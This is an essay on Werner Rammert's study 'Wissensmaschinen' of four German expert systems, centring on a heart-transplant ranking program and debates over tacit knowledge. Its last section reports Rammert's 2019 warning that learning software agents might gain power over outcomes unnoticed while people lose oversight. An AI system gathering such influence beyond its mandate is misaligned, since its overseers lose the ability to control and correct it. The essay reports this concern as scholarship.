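# Werner Rammert's "Wissensmaschinen" study of expert systems as a social construction

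## The study and the technology it examined

*Wissensmaschinen* ("Knowledge Machines") is a German sociological study of expert systems, published by Campus in 1998. An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules and facts drawn from human specialists. Werner Rammert, a sociologist of technology, and his colleagues followed the building and use of four such programs, one in a heart transplant clinic, one in an insurance group and two in large industrial companies. They concluded that scientific ideas about artificial intelligence had rather little influence on how the programs turned out, and that more depended on the computer specialists who wrote the rules and the organisations that were supposed to use them. Three of the four systems failed at the job their builders intended. The insurer's succeeded because management was strong enough to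 push it through.

### How an expert system works

A payroll program follows steps that its programmer fixed in advance, which works when somebody has a complete theory of the task. Nobody has such a theory for finding the fault in a broken machine, where knowledge is fragmentary and the relevant fragment depends on the case. Wachsmuth and Meyer-Fujara (1994), in *Wissensbasierte Informationsverarbeitung mit Expertensystemen*, an introduction to the technology for sociologists, call such fields "diffuse" and explain how an expert system handles them. Its knowledge base holds the specialist's rules, the data on the case and any interim results. A separate problem-solving part compares the rules with the data, applies a rule that fits, stores the result and starts again. Ideally, the specialist only has to state what to do in each situation, and the data determine the order of the steps.

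Here is an invented example from machine repair, with no real system behind it. The knowledge base for a bottling plant contains four rules:

1. If the motor hums and the shaft does not turn, then the drive is blocked.
2. If the drive is blocked and the last greasing was more than 2,000 running hours ago, then suspect a seized bearing.
3. If there is a suspicion of a seized bearing, then measure the bearing's temperature.
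4. If there is a suspicion of a seized bearing and its temperature is above 90 °C, then replace the bearing.

A fitter types in that the motor hums, the shaft stands still and the last greasing was 2,600 running hours ago. On the first pass only rule 1 fits these facts, so the program adds "drive blocked" to its store. Rule 2 now fits as well and adds a suspected seized bearing. Rule 3 then displays a request for a temperature measurement. The fitter takes the measurement and enters 110 °C, and rule 4 produces the recommendation to replace the bearing. Nobody had programmed this sequence in advance, and with other facts the program would have taken a different route or stopped after the first pass.

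Wachsmuth and Meyer-Fujara give a pair of medical rules with the same structure. In the first rule, a stiff neck, high fever and clouded consciousness together lead to a suspicion of meningitis. In the second, that suspicion leads to an instruction to examine the spinal fluid.

Suppose that a dropped spanner has jammed the shaft. The program will still treat the bearing as the likely fault and tell the fitter to measure its temperature. When she reports 25 °C, it has no rule left to apply, whereas a human colleague would look for the spanner. Wachsmuth and Meyer-Fujara call this the "cliff and plateau" effect. Performance is high across a small area and drops abruptly at its edge, while human experts can fall back on layers of increasingly general knowledge.

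A system developer, also called a knowledge engineer, has to get the rules from the specialists, a task known as knowledge acquisition. The developer collects the expert's statements, mostly in interviews, turns them into a formal description, designs a system around it and writes the code. Wachsmuth and Meyer-Fujara insist that this transfer is not neutral, because developers first form their own picture of what the expert does and then program that picture. Experts can also hold firm but mistaken beliefs about how they reach their judgements, and some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they cannot put it into words. This seemingly technical job therefore centres on a conversation between two professions, which a sociologist can observe.

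### The German boom and what came of it

Until the late 1970s, AI researchers had mostly failed to deliver the spectacular results they promised. Expert systems seemed likely to change that. Frederichs and Rader (1993), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Härtetest der kommerziellen Praxis*, describe how reports of working systems, above all from the United States, persuaded politicians as well as researchers. Governments around the world declared AI a key technology and launched large funding programmes under the slogan of a "fifth generation" of computers. West Germany also made AI a university subject and set up research institutes for it. Big firms experimented, and new companies were founded to build expert systems for paying customers. A commission of inquiry of the federal parliament (Bundestag) chose expert systems in production and medicine as one of its examples for technology assessment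 and ordered a series of studies.

Expert systems did not achieve the market success that many had forecast. Frederichs and Rader, who worked at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, had planned to study the systems in daily use but dropped the plan because they could find hardly any being used that way. Many of the users they did find still treated their system as a provisional experiment. The commercial developers were cheerful and happy to talk, so Frederichs and Rader interviewed them instead.

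"Wissensmaschinen" explains the mismatch by arguing that customers benefited from the software houses' services, during development and often long after, as well as from the finished program. The benefit from these services was real, but it was vaguer than the achievements advertised during the boom and harder to defend in public.

It is difficult to say how few expert systems were actually in use. Frederichs and Rader acknowledge that the users they met may not have been representative, and that firms had reasons to keep quiet, because a knowledge base can reveal company secrets and AI had come to seem somewhat unserious. Developers also used the term "expert systems" loosely, applying it to programs that lacked the features critics were worried about. Wachsmuth and Meyer-Fujara, AI researchers at Bielefeld, were more optimistic when they addressed the German sociologists' congress in autumn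 1992. They presented expert systems as AI's most successful field of application at the time, with quite a few in routine use for diagnosing technical faults and for configuration, the job of assembling a complex product from compatible parts. But they too conceded that, apart from highly specialised systems, expert systems had not made it into practical use.

XCON, the showpiece expert system of the period, configured VAX computers to customers' orders for the American manufacturer Digital Equipment. Wachsmuth and Meyer-Fujara cite it as a success because it had done this for years, but Frederichs and Rader quote a description of it as an "unmaintainable dinosaur". As the number of rules grows, a system becomes hard to extend and hard to keep free of contradictions. Keeping a system small can also cause problems. Frederichs and Rader report that a narrowly limited system in the car industry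 became superfluous because its users soon learned what it would answer.

By 1993, numerous technology assessments had tried to estimate the effects of expert systems on society, but they had almost no practical use of the systems to draw on. Critics wrote about idealised systems, which they pieced together from what some developers claimed or imagined. They discussed unemployment among experts and who would be liable when a program decided on its own, although existing systems gave little cause for either worry.

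### Technology genesis research and the guiding vision

Rammert's group approached the subject through technology genesis research (*Technikgeneseforschung*), the study of how a technology gets its form, rather than through traditional assessment of what a technology will do once it exists. Schlese's *Technikgeneseforschung als Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1995) is an insider's fairly sceptical survey of the field. One important German base was the Wissenschaftszentrum Berlin, a social research institute, where the work grew out of a failed attempt to set up permanent monitoring of technical change. Its researchers wrote histories of the diesel engine and the typewriter, while researchers elsewhere studied the telephone and the West German space programme.

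Technology genesis researchers were united in opposing technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. They tended to attribute this belief to technology assessment researchers too, though Schlese admits that this portrayal was stylised.

They replaced it with social construction, the claim that a technology's form and working depend on choices and negotiations among people, and not on technical logic alone. In Schlese's version, an application may become established only once it no longer meets physical, psychological or social obstacles, but these limits still leave room for its concrete form to have been different. The application is also never quite finished, because the people who use it have to make it their own again and again.

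The field placed much of its hope in the guiding vision (*Leitbild*), a shared picture of a future technology that is said to steer the people developing it. Meinolf Dierkes and his colleagues in Berlin had worked out the idea. As Rammert (2000) summarises it in *Nicht-explizites Wissen in Soziologie und Sozionik*, such a vision is supposed to get people from different specialist cultures to work in the same direction without exact targets, and also to limit what they notice. A machine that reasons like an expert would be a vision of this sort.

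Rammert contrasts a vision with what he calls a cultural model, meaning the habits of perceiving, judging and acting that come with a design tradition, the style of a country or company, or earlier engineers' technical decisions. These habits influence developers without their noticing. The distinction matters in practice because people can argue about a vision in public but may not know that they have the habits.

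Schlese doubts that anyone can steer technology with a guiding vision either, because a vision works only as long as the designers believe in it, and outsiders can't control that. He also sees a contradiction in genesis researchers maintaining that technical development is open while wanting to predict and shape it. If it is as open as they say, it is hard to see what they could base predictions on.

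Expert systems were a good place to try this out. AI was a clear example of a technology with a guiding vision, and the public debate assumed that this vision determined the applications. Rammert later recalled that the debate took place almost entirely among AI researchers, linguists and philosophers, with very few sociologists who had done fieldwork. The enthusiasts and many of the critics were therefore arguing about the idea of AI. His group wanted to know what shapes a system as it moves from that idea, through programming, to everyday use in an organisation.

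### The project and the book

The fieldwork very probably belongs to the "WKO" project, which ran from January 1990 to December 1992. Rammert and Rüdiger Weingarten led it, and Michael Schlese and Josef Wehner did the research. Schlese gives its full title, which translates as "Construction and application of expert systems: consequences for knowledge, communication and organisation"; WKO stands for the German words for knowledge, communication and organisation. The project was based at both the sociology institute of the Free University of Berlin and the faculty of linguistics and literary studies at Bielefeld University. This pairing was unusual for a study of software, but it makes sense if the work consisted mainly of interviews. In almost the same years, Thomas Malsch and two colleagues at Dortmund were studying expert systems alongside conventional data processing, with more emphasis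 on assessment.

In four cases the researchers took part in development and design while observing the process. They worked within a larger consortium that was assessing the consequences of AI. For the transplant clinic, they also analysed the records of all the interview sessions between the developers and the medical experts to trace how a surgeon's statement changed as it became a rule.

This let them observe systems during development, which the assessments of the time did not do, including systems that failed and that no company would have advertised. But they were not neutral observers. Rammert calls their participation constructive, which suggests that they had some influence on what they observed, though he does not say how much. The interview records are better evidence in this respect, since another reader could in principle examine them and reach a different conclusion. In *Produktion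 von und mit „Wissensmaschinen“*, a chapter on the "knowledge society" that reuses the book's title word, Rammert (2000) warns against grand diagnoses of society without enough empirical support, which the four cases were at least an attempt to provide.

The 1998 book probably reports the WKO project, since it covers the same subject and involves largely the same people. It is usually credited to Rammert, Schlese, Wagner and Wehner, but Rammert's own citation two decades later lists Weingarten instead of Wagner and words the subtitle differently. Weingarten has an obvious claim to authorship because he co-led the project. His 1991 post-doctoral thesis at Bielefeld was also about the construction of language "in the technical medium", and Rammert's version of the subtitle similarly refers to the construction of "a technical medium". It remains unsettled whether Wagner, Weingarten or both should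 be listed with Rammert, Schlese and Wehner.

The project's dates, title and staff come from Schlese's 1995 report. The account of the clinic and the outcomes of the other three systems come from Rammert's later retellings, not from the book itself. He describes the cases briefly, to illustrate an argument that many different people and structures share the power to shape a technology. His retellings are therefore a good source on how each system ended, but less informative about how it was built.

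## The transplant clinic: turning surgeons' judgement into rules

Rammert describes the heart transplant clinic in more detail than the other three cases. Its program, called "OP-Manager" (OP is German shorthand for surgery), was meant to make the order of heart transplants objective. Until then the clinic had kept a card index of waiting patients, and the staff moved a card when they thought someone's turn should come sooner or later. One of the surgeons helped develop the program.

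Rammert thinks that organisations wanted expert systems partly to weaken their specialists. Once an organisation had its experts' knowledge in a machine, it could bargain harder with them and eventually do without them. This motive fits the clinic rather badly, because no program was going to perform the transplants. The surgeons stood to lose mainly the freedom to rank patients without giving reasons.

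### From the interview to the rule

The developers began by questioning the surgeons over a series of sessions. They assumed that the knowledge of a field forms a complete and orderly body of rules that they only had to collect. Rammert complains that they knew nothing about the methods of social research and treated knowledge like a raw material. He considers standard interviews unsuitable for tacit knowledge and suggests joining in the work, filming it or asking people to comment on it as they go. At the clinic, this might have meant standing beside the card index and asking whoever moved a card why.

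Some of the rules the developers coded from the interviews covered the medical signs that make a transplant urgent. Others covered the signs that a heart will be compatible with the patient's immune system. The rules also included personal criteria for judging whether a transplant would succeed, last or do particular good.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a surgeon says older patients usually do worse, although she has seen people of seventy recover better than people of fifty. The developer cannot program "usually", so he asks her for an age. She hesitates, then says 65, and he writes a rule that takes two points off the score of anyone older. Later he notices that two patients can end up with the same score, which the surgeon never mentioned, so he adds his own rule that the patient who has waited longer goes first. The program now contains a version of her remark about age that she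 would have rejected at the start of the conversation, and a tie-breaking rule that nobody at the clinic suggested.

Rammert's group concluded from the session records that an "asymmetric translation" had taken place. Rammert reports that the developers took over some of the rules the experts had stated, redefined others and added new ones. When the surgeons left a statement ambivalent, the developers insisted on an unambiguous version, because they could not program anything else, and the surgeons eventually gave in. The developers did not need to know more about hearts than the surgeons to have this power, because they decided which statements could go into the program and therefore what counted as knowledge there.

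Rammert thinks the surgeons had good reasons, drawn from experience, for staying ambivalent, and no doubt they often did. But some of the questions were embarrassing as well as difficult, such as whether a member of parliament may go ahead of other patients. A surgeon who has to answer that while somebody takes minutes has a reason to be vague, regardless of her experience. The session records are good evidence that the surgeons hedged and then gave way, but much weaker evidence of why they hedged.

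Rammert compares the developers' power with the design of Facebook's "Like" button, which he would have preferred with a matching "dislike" or a five-point scale. A finer scale would not have solved the surgeons' problem, because even with a precise score for every patient on every criterion, somebody still had to combine the scores.

### Weights that nobody had agreed on

In another invented example of this difficulty, a program scores two patients from 0 to 10 for urgency and for compatibility with the available heart, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

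| Patient | Urgency | Compatibility | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 7.2 | 6.6 |

B gets the heart if urgency has the lower weight, and A gets it if urgency has the higher one. The order flips at a weight of two thirds, where both patients score 7. Better measurements would not settle the choice, because the doctors could agree on all four scores and still disagree about the weights.

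Suppose that the clinic's staff, using their cards, put A ahead of B. A few weeks later they choose patient D, with 7 for urgency and 6 for compatibility, over patient C, with 9 and 3. Putting A first requires a weight above two thirds for urgency, but putting D first requires one below 0.6, so no single pair of weights produces both decisions. The developer has to treat one of them as a mistake or find a further criterion that explains the difference. The staff may have been applying such a criterion, or they may have been inconsistent, and they never had to find out which while they used cards.

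The real clinic had to combine more than two criteria. Rammert mentions the weighting of the medical indicators, the patient's age and health behaviour, competition from neighbouring clinics and the question about members of parliament. The clinic had no clear order of priority for these. The card index worked without one because the staff negotiated each case among themselves, out of the patients' sight, following unstated rules of fairness. A program needed a general rule, but the one Rammert gives as an example, moving members of parliament up five places, was plainly unacceptable.

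So the OP-Manager failed as the clinic's system, but the surgeon who had helped develop it kept it for himself, to check his own decisions for gaps and mistakes. For that he did not need weights that the whole clinic accepted. If he preferred patient A and the program put B first, he could look at the compatibility figures again and then do what he thought right.

### How Germany allocates hearts now

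Rammert concludes that formal systems cannot find the right mix of such criteria or weigh them to suit the situation, and that the people involved have to negotiate and compromise. Germany has had written rules for this decision since its Transplantation Act came into force on 1 December 1997, probably about five years after the group's fieldwork ended. Rammert still drew the same conclusion two decades after the Act took effect, without discussing it.

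A clinic can no longer decide by itself which of its patients is next for a heart. Eurotransplant, a foundation in Leiden in the Netherlands, allocates donor organs and has to treat the waiting lists of all German centres as one national list. The Act requires it to follow rules that match the state of medical science, with particular regard to urgency and the prospect of success. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) draws up these rules. Those for hearts are in its *Richtlinie für die Wartelistenführung und die Organvermittlung zur Herz- und Herz-Lungen-Transplantation*, whose current version took effect on 13 July 2026. Eurotransplant has to allocate every type of organ using an algorithm whose weights are open to continual review.

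Most of the questions that defeated the OP-Manager now have at least a partial official answer:

- **Members of parliament.** A patient's chances must not depend on social status or money.
- **Neighbouring clinics.** Nor may they depend on where the patient lives or which centre's list the patient is on.
- **Age.** For children, adolescents and young adults, Eurotransplant takes into account the damage that waiting does to their development.
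- **Health behaviour.** Before listing a patient, doctors must assess "adherence", meaning the patient's willingness and ability to go along with treatment and check-ups. A persistent lack of it rules out a transplant.

Patients in immediate danger of death have priority. Waiting time also counts, and people with a rare blood group get some preference to make up for their bad luck.

The rules specific to hearts are much more detailed, and are close to the knowledge base of an expert system. The Bundesärztekammer's *Beschlussempfehlung für einen Vorschlag der Ständigen Kommission Organtransplantation* (2026), a draft of the next revision, has three levels, "high urgency", "elective" and "not transplantable", and a long catalogue of grounds for high urgency. The catalogue includes, for example, a separate list of complications for patients with a long-term heart pump, such as infection of the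 device and repeated clots in the pump.

Urgency and the prospect of success are hard to combine because patients in very urgent need typically have more complications or poorer prospects, according to *Dringlichkeit und Erfolgsaussicht in den Richtlinien zur Organtransplantation* (2019), and the shortage of organs makes this conflict more noticeable. Ferentzi and Schmitt (2025), writing from the Charité hospital's heart centre in Berlin, describe the legal dispute in *Bedeutung der psychosozialen Versorgung vor einer Herztransplantation*. Under the German constitution every life has equal worth, and nobody may weigh one against another. Many lawyers infer that the prospect of success may serve only to set aside patients who would gain very little from a transplant. Gerhard Dannecker and Anne Franziska Streng-Baunemann allow it a larger role, arguing that it may count together with urgency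 if the aim is to save as many recipients as possible, but not if the aim is to get the best organ function across all patients.

If compatibility in the invented example stands for the prospect of success, the choice between 0.4 and 0.2 is partly a question of constitutional law. Neither the developers nor the surgeons at one clinic had the authority to settle that question.

### Does this refute Rammert?

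Taken literally, Rammert's claim is wrong. Eurotransplant allocates hearts with an algorithm that combines criteria of just this sort. He could reply that he meant *appropriate* weighing, and that official weights may still be bad. That is true, but the staff's choices with the card index may have been bad too, and no outsider could check them.

His point about negotiation holds up much better. *Kriterien der Organverteilung*, published by the Humanistische Union, a German civil rights organisation, describes how contentious allocation was while parliament was preparing the Act. The Greens and some Social Democrats backed a rival bill whose allocation clause differed from the one about success and urgency. *Hard Choices Softened Locally* describes Eurotransplant's new kidney algorithm as a "rule choice" with serious ethical, legal and political implications, made after the foundation had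 analysed the likely consequences of alternative rules.

Negotiation over the rules also continues. The medical association's board adopted the current heart guideline in December 2025, and the federal health ministry approved it in June 2026. The draft of the next revision is dated 24 June, almost three weeks before the current version took effect. Among other things, it concerns the ranking of highly immunised patients, whose antibodies make it hard to find a compatible heart.

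People still have to reach a compromise, but they now do so in advance, for all patients, and with a mandate from parliament. The OP-Manager's developers tried to get the same result from interviews at one hospital. Their lack of authority explains the failure better than any general limit of formal systems does. Rammert's wording supports this explanation, since he writes that it was not permissible to formulate the rules so clearly, rather than that it was impossible.

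Some decisions remain with people who know the case. At each transplant centre, a conference of three senior doctors decides who goes on the waiting list. One comes from the surgical side of the treatment, one from the non-surgical side, and the third must work in a field with no direct part in transplants. They aim for unanimity but can decide by majority. When a heart becomes available, the centre normally has half an hour to accept or refuse it. If it accepts, the team that travels to remove the heart makes the final decision on the spot, after inspecting it and feeling the coronary arteries, according to the LMU Klinikum's *Voraussetzungen und Möglichkeiten einer Herztransplantation*.

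Adherence is probably the criterion closest to what Rammert had in mind. It can change over time, and the reasons for it may lie outside the patient's control. Ferentzi and Schmitt point out that a psychologist's assessment can help keep a patient off the list, which conflicts with the psychologist's duty to help that patient. They recommend that different people do the assessment and the treatment. If a patient needs life support at once and there is no time for a full assessment, they want medical urgency to come before psychosocial doubts. They think such emergencies indicate that hospitals need formal decision procedures. Clinicians who make these judgements are therefore asking for more written rules, although they also insist on constant discussion within the team.

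### Did the card index deserve protection?

Rammert says that the clinic had managed better with the cards, and this view has some merit. Staff who know their patients can respond to a circumstance that no rule foresaw, and colleagues who have to agree with one another can restrain each other's favouritism. But a patient whose card moved back did not learn of it and could not object, and nobody who stood to lose took part in negotiating what was fair.

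Rammert even cites the way staff intuitively moved prominent patients' cards forward as an example of "legitimate practice" that explicit rules can clash with. "Legitimate" can hardly mean more here than that the staff accepted it. If nobody was prepared to defend the rule in writing, that counts against the practice at least as much as against the program. Perhaps the written rule was broader than the practice, and the staff had moved a politician forward only when there was also a medical reason. Rammert mentions no such reasons, and with a card index nobody could have checked them afterwards. By demanding a clear rule, the developers at least brought the question into the open, which served the other patients even though the program failed.

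The staff's freedom to make exceptions for unusual medical cases was worth keeping, and some of it has survived. For instance, a patient who needs a heart together with another organ can sometimes get preference, but this requires an audit at Eurotransplant unless the other organ is a kidney. The Bundesärztekammer also requires a record of every allocation decision and the reasons for it, including a centre's refusal of a heart. The members of the transplant conference have to sign their decision to put a patient on the list.

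## What the study concluded about the limits of rule-based AI

Rammert's group concluded that an expert system can work only once the people around it have formed new unwritten rules for using it. This conclusion was more practical than much of the early debate about AI, which concerned what a computer could never know. Rammert explained the reasoning in 2000, two years after the book appeared.

### Taking rules out of a practice and putting them back

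Rammert's group regarded a knowledge base as a new model of the expert's work. At the clinic, for example, the developers reworked the surgeons' rules. The group called this stage disembedding (*Entbettung*), in which developers take rules out of a working practice to build a system from them.

Writing down more rules does not make all the relevant knowledge explicit, because each new rule requires further knowledge that it leaves unstated. In the invented bottling plant, the first rule begins "if the motor hums", so somebody has to be able to tell a hum from a rattle. The developer could define a hum by its pitch and loudness, but then the fitter has to know where to hold the microphone and which neighbouring machines to switch off first. Rammert connects this regress with the later philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from use. Josef Wehner, one of the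 project's researchers, argued in 1995 that any attempt to codify a field also produces things that can't be represented, or can't be represented yet. Rammert also quotes the 1998 book, which describes tacit knowledge as an "irreducible" part of how people find their way in the world.

However, the regress only causes trouble if a program's users lack the knowledge that the program depends on but does not contain. A fitter with ten years' experience does not need a definition of humming, so a program for such fitters can do without one.

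The last stage is re-embedding (*Wiedereinbettung*), or fitting the finished system back into a practice. Rammert describes it as restoring unstated rules or forming new ones. After a few months of using the system, the fitters at the bottling plant might look for dropped tools before they type anything in, and call a particular colleague when the program's advice doesn't match the noise. These habits would not be in the manual. Rammert thinks a knowledge-based system would not run without such a period of trying things out.

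Rammert (2002), in *The Governance of Knowledge, Limited*, adds that explicit and non-explicit knowledge can grow at once, so there is no "zero-sum-game" between them. An organisation that computerises its work has to spell out its rules, goals and quality standards, and its staff then need to know how to work with them. He cites the 1998 book for the underlying idea that knowledge is more a competence to do something than a good that people can store and ship. By that standard, a patent claim is a package of information until somebody knows how to use it, and the "knowledge machines" of the book's title hold no knowledge by themselves.

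### Three conditions for a working system

In his 2000 summary, Rammert names three conditions under which the newly built models worked:

1. The explicit rules did not conflict with legitimate practice.
2. The system did not restrict the unstated rules of professional practice too much.
3. People had room to renegotiate the system's use and try it out.

The printed German reverses the third condition, making success depend on there being *no* such room ("keine Spielräume"). This is probably a slip, since Rammert immediately argues that a system cannot run without experimental embedding. He also joins the conditions with "or" rather than the expected "and", so he may have begun by listing what success requires and ended with a cause of failure.

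The clinic fits the first condition well if we accept Rammert's generous use of "legitimate" to describe how staff moved prominent patients' cards. The surgeon who kept the program for himself fits the other two conditions because he could overrule it and decide what to use it for.

The insurance group's system, the only one of the four that succeeded as intended, is harder to fit to the list, because Rammert attributes its success to management's superior power and does not report that the staff had much room to renegotiate anything. Perhaps they did, and management's backing only gave the system time to settle in. But a strong enough management may also be able to do without the third condition, by making staff adapt to the system whether or not the system is changed to suit them. In that case, the full list applies only when users are able to refuse the system.

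The second condition is difficult to apply before a system is launched, because "too much" restriction has no measure. If the only sign of excessive restriction is that the system failed, the condition does not explain the failure. An observer would have to identify in advance which unstated rules the work depends on and which of them the program will block. The group was in a fairly good position to do this, since it watched systems during development, but Rammert's summary does not report any such forecast.

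### The "technical medium" of the subtitle

The book's subtitle refers to the social construction of a "technical medium". Rammert (1999), in *Relations That Constitute Technology and Media That Make a Difference*, uses "medium" broadly, to mean any material that takes a shape easily and then keeps it. Fine sand is a worse medium for signs than wax or paper because it takes writing well but soon loses it.

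Rammert treats technology as a fixed link between a cause and an effect that people can rely on without thinking about its meaning. People can fix such a link in three kinds of material. Military drill fixes it in human bodies, a machine in physical things, and a computer program in signs, which he calls "algorithmization". He does not discuss the subtitle in this essay, but an expert system is presumably a technical medium of the third kind. Its builders take a way of working that people followed by habit and write it in symbols.

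Rammert considers people an imperfect medium because they never repeat a routine as reliably as a machine does, though they can drop it when the situation changes. A program is made of signs, which allow the most precise links and do not wear out, but somebody has to put great effort into making its inputs and outputs fit its surroundings. For example, a fitter has to turn a noise into the word "hums" for the program, and later carry out its instruction to "replace the bearing".

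### Rival accounts of tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that we know more than we can say. In his example, people recognise a face at once, as a whole, but cannot list the features they go by. Rammert reports that Polanyi also thought formalising all knowledge would be self-destructive, because someone who attends to every detail loses sight of the whole. Rammert concludes that making knowledge explicit becomes a loss beyond some point, although theory cannot specify where that point lies.

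The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used Polanyi's idea to criticize AI. Using his example of riding a bicycle, they argued that beginners learn by explicit rules, but skilled people act from experience and a feeling for what is right. If they are right, an expert pressed for rules may give a developer something like the instructions she would give a beginner, because her own skill no longer depends on rules she can state. This is a serious objection to expert systems built from interviews, but it does not rule out a program that reaches the same results another way.

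Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, firmly believed in tacit knowledge. He had found that British laboratories succeeded in copying a new type of laser, the TEA laser, only where someone on the team had spent a long time with the people who developed the first one. But he denied that tacit knowledge in itself prevents mechanisation. A worker who spray-paints chairs uses plenty of it, and a machine can still reproduce his movements.

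Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew the boundary differently, between two kinds of action. They called an action "mimeomorphic" if a machine can reproduce it by copying behaviour, and "polymorphic" if it needs new knowledge as the situation changes. Balancing on a bicycle is mimeomorphic, so a machine could in principle do it. Cycling in traffic is polymorphic because other road users keep creating new situations, and Collins and Kusch thought no machine could do it.

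Collins also argued that machines do not process any knowledge, even a beginner's, because knowledge belongs to groups of people. Users supply what the machine lacks. For example, a pocket calculator works because its user has at least a vague idea of counting and of what the sum is for.

Rammert gives this last point more weight than any boundary between kinds of action. He proposes asking under what conditions computers work instead of searching for fixed limits. This is clearly a better question for a sociologist, who can observe whether a system becomes established but not whether a computer is unable in principle to do something. Rammert still thinks that nobody can put all of an expert's knowledge into words, but he denies that this decides whether a given system will be useful.

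Stephen Turner, an American philosopher of social science, criticised the concept of tacit knowledge, which all these writers share. He called it a "catchall for that which we do not yet understand", an empty label, because nobody can break it down into simple components. Theorists in Wittgenstein's tradition rejected both his criticism and his reason for it. Rammert reports their reply without going into the debate, but it has force, because recognising a face is a real ability whether or not anyone can divide it into parts.

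Turner's complaint is still a useful warning for a study of failed computer systems, because "the tacit knowledge was missing" can explain any failure after the event. The complaint does not apply to Collins's laser study, which ties tacit knowledge to something an outsider can check, whether a laboratory had a member who had visited another with a working laser. The clinic is a weaker case, because the session records do not establish why the surgeons hedged.

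### Systems that learn from examples

The group studied symbolic AI, in which developers write down symbols and rules. In the 1999 essay, Rammert distinguished the "knowledge machines" of this tradition from connectionism, which took the brain as its model. Today's leading systems come from connectionism. Their builders give a program a huge number of examples and let it adjust its internal numbers until its output fits them, so nobody needs to interview an expert about her rules. Rammert wrote in 2002 that computerising work presupposes explicit rules, but that requirement has since largely gone. What these systems learn is not explicit, although the procedure for training them is.

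Polanyi's own example was recognising a face, and he was right that people cannot state how they do it. Phones nevertheless now unlock when they recognise their owner's face, and their makers achieved this without writing down how people recognise one another. It was therefore wrong to conclude from Polanyi's point that computers would never recognise faces.

The claim about traffic has also fared badly. Collins and Kusch expected machines to fail there because other people constantly create new situations. Waymo's driverless taxis face such situations all day as they carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic in San Francisco and other American cities. A car does not have to balance, but Collins and Kusch had already conceded that machines could do that.

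A defender of Collins could reply that the cars get human help. Waymo restricts them to areas it has prepared for, and its staff can give a car remote guidance in unclear situations. This fits his point that users make up for what machines lack, but the claim as Rammert reports it still fails, because the car does most of its driving among strangers without such guidance. A defender could also reply that driving in traffic must have been mimeomorphic all along. The distinction would then be useless for prediction, since we could tell which kind of action something was only after a machine had succeeded at it.

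Learning from examples would not have solved the clinic's problem, however, because the staff's preferences would have entered the program without anyone having to defend them. If developers had trained a program on years of decisions from the card index, they would not have needed to ask the surgeons for weights, and the program might have imitated the staff quite well, including any habit of moving politicians forward. Rammert's first condition, that explicit rules must not clash with practice, would have caused no difficulty because there would have been no explicit rule to object to.

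Learned systems are not subject to the limit that the study found in writing rules down, but the question of who may decide what the system should do applies to them fully and is easier to miss.

### Do learned systems still need re-embedding?

Re-embedding concerns the people around a system, so it could matter just as much when the system has learned its task. An accountant who uses a chatbot every day finds out which answers to check and how to phrase requests so that they aren't misinterpreted, but she would probably struggle to write a complete guide for her successor. Chatbots may even require more of this work than expert systems did. The rules in a knowledge base stayed the same until somebody edited them, whereas a chatbot's supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year, and some of the accountant's habits will no longer suit the new one.

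In 2000 Rammert discussed multi-agent systems, in which many small programs with limited tasks cooperate without a central program controlling them. When such a system learns, living with it is more demanding than learning to live with a fixed set of rules. Rammert argued that people have to keep checking whether it still serves its original goals and, if its behaviour has drifted, decide whether to correct it or adopt the new goals as their own.

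Rammert also argued that the quality of such systems is hard to measure from results alone. A system may work well because it imitates social processes successfully, or because its users willingly adapt to poor software and compensate for its weaknesses. He therefore wanted trials in real use, in which researchers observe how people adjust to the system, how they adjust it to their needs, and how it changes their attitudes. Checking that users accept the program and that it runs without errors on a test computer would not show any of this.

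By the same reasoning, his claim could turn out to be false if a system performed as well on its first day in a workplace as it did a year later, and equally well with staff who had never seen it before, because re-embedding would then have contributed little. A driverless taxi comes fairly close to this for its passengers, who only have to get in and shut the door. But fire crews in San Francisco had to work out how to deal with a car that blocks their way and has no driver to speak to. This was re-embedding of a sort, though it fell on people who had not chosen to use the system.

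Rammert's claim that no system runs without new unstated rules is therefore doubtful as a general law. It does seem likely that the more a system's output needs interpreting before anyone can act on it, the more its success depends on habits its users develop for themselves. The advice that expert systems gave professionals needed a lot of interpreting, while a taxi ride needs very little.

### Distributed agency and the warning of 2019

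If a system works only together with its users, it is not obvious who is doing the work. Rammert gives the example of translating from Chinese into German. He argues that a translator without dictionaries or other aids is a fiction, and so is a translation program without a competent user. The work of translating is spread across people and technical aids. Rammert calls this distributed agency, and it became the main theme of his later work.

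*Technik als verteilte Aktion* (Rammert 2002) applies the idea to cooperating robots, multi-agent systems and air traffic. It uses "interaction" for what technical units do with one another and "interactivity" for what goes on between them and people. Rammert's later paper *Where the action is* argues that researchers should study the whole mixture of people, machines and programs, not the organisation or the technology separately. It also describes "framed interactivity", an arrangement between a master commanding a slave and a fully autonomous system. His recent book, *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, extends the theory to current AI and asks how autonomy and control are spread across people and technical systems.

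Rammert goes further than Collins, who held that initiative and interpretation remained with humans. He grants software a degree of agency when it becomes active by itself and produces results that nobody foresaw, though he does not credit it with intentions. The word "agency" may suggest more than he means. He means that events become less predictable for the user, which one can accept without treating a program as a colleague.

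By 2019 Rammert was worried about software agents that learn. He compared software agents to a company's authorised signatory, who may make contracts within limits set by the employer. Such an agent decides how to carry out a task, while others set the goal. A learning system, however, can change its own rules as it runs, and people may be unable to follow its reasons. Rammert warned that if it also has vast amounts of data about human behaviour, it could acquire the greater power to shape what happens, without anyone noticing and while still acting on people's behalf.

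Rammert described several ways people could lose control to AI systems. A system that evaluates possible goals and presents the best ones has already done much of the choosing. People may also be unable to intervene because the consequences have become too complex to control, or may lack the competence to supervise decisions when they don't know how the system makes them. Rammert was concerned that people would hand over control out of convenience, to other people as well as to machines, and he dismissed the science-fiction story in which an AI consciously seizes power.

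The warning is in tension with the hopeful side of Rammert's earlier argument. In 2000, he argued that the unstated habits people formed around a system made it work, and he wanted organisations to leave room for them. But accepting the program's advice can become an unstated rule in the same way, case by case, without anyone deciding on it. For example, a fitter who has seen the program be right forty times may stop looking for the spanner.
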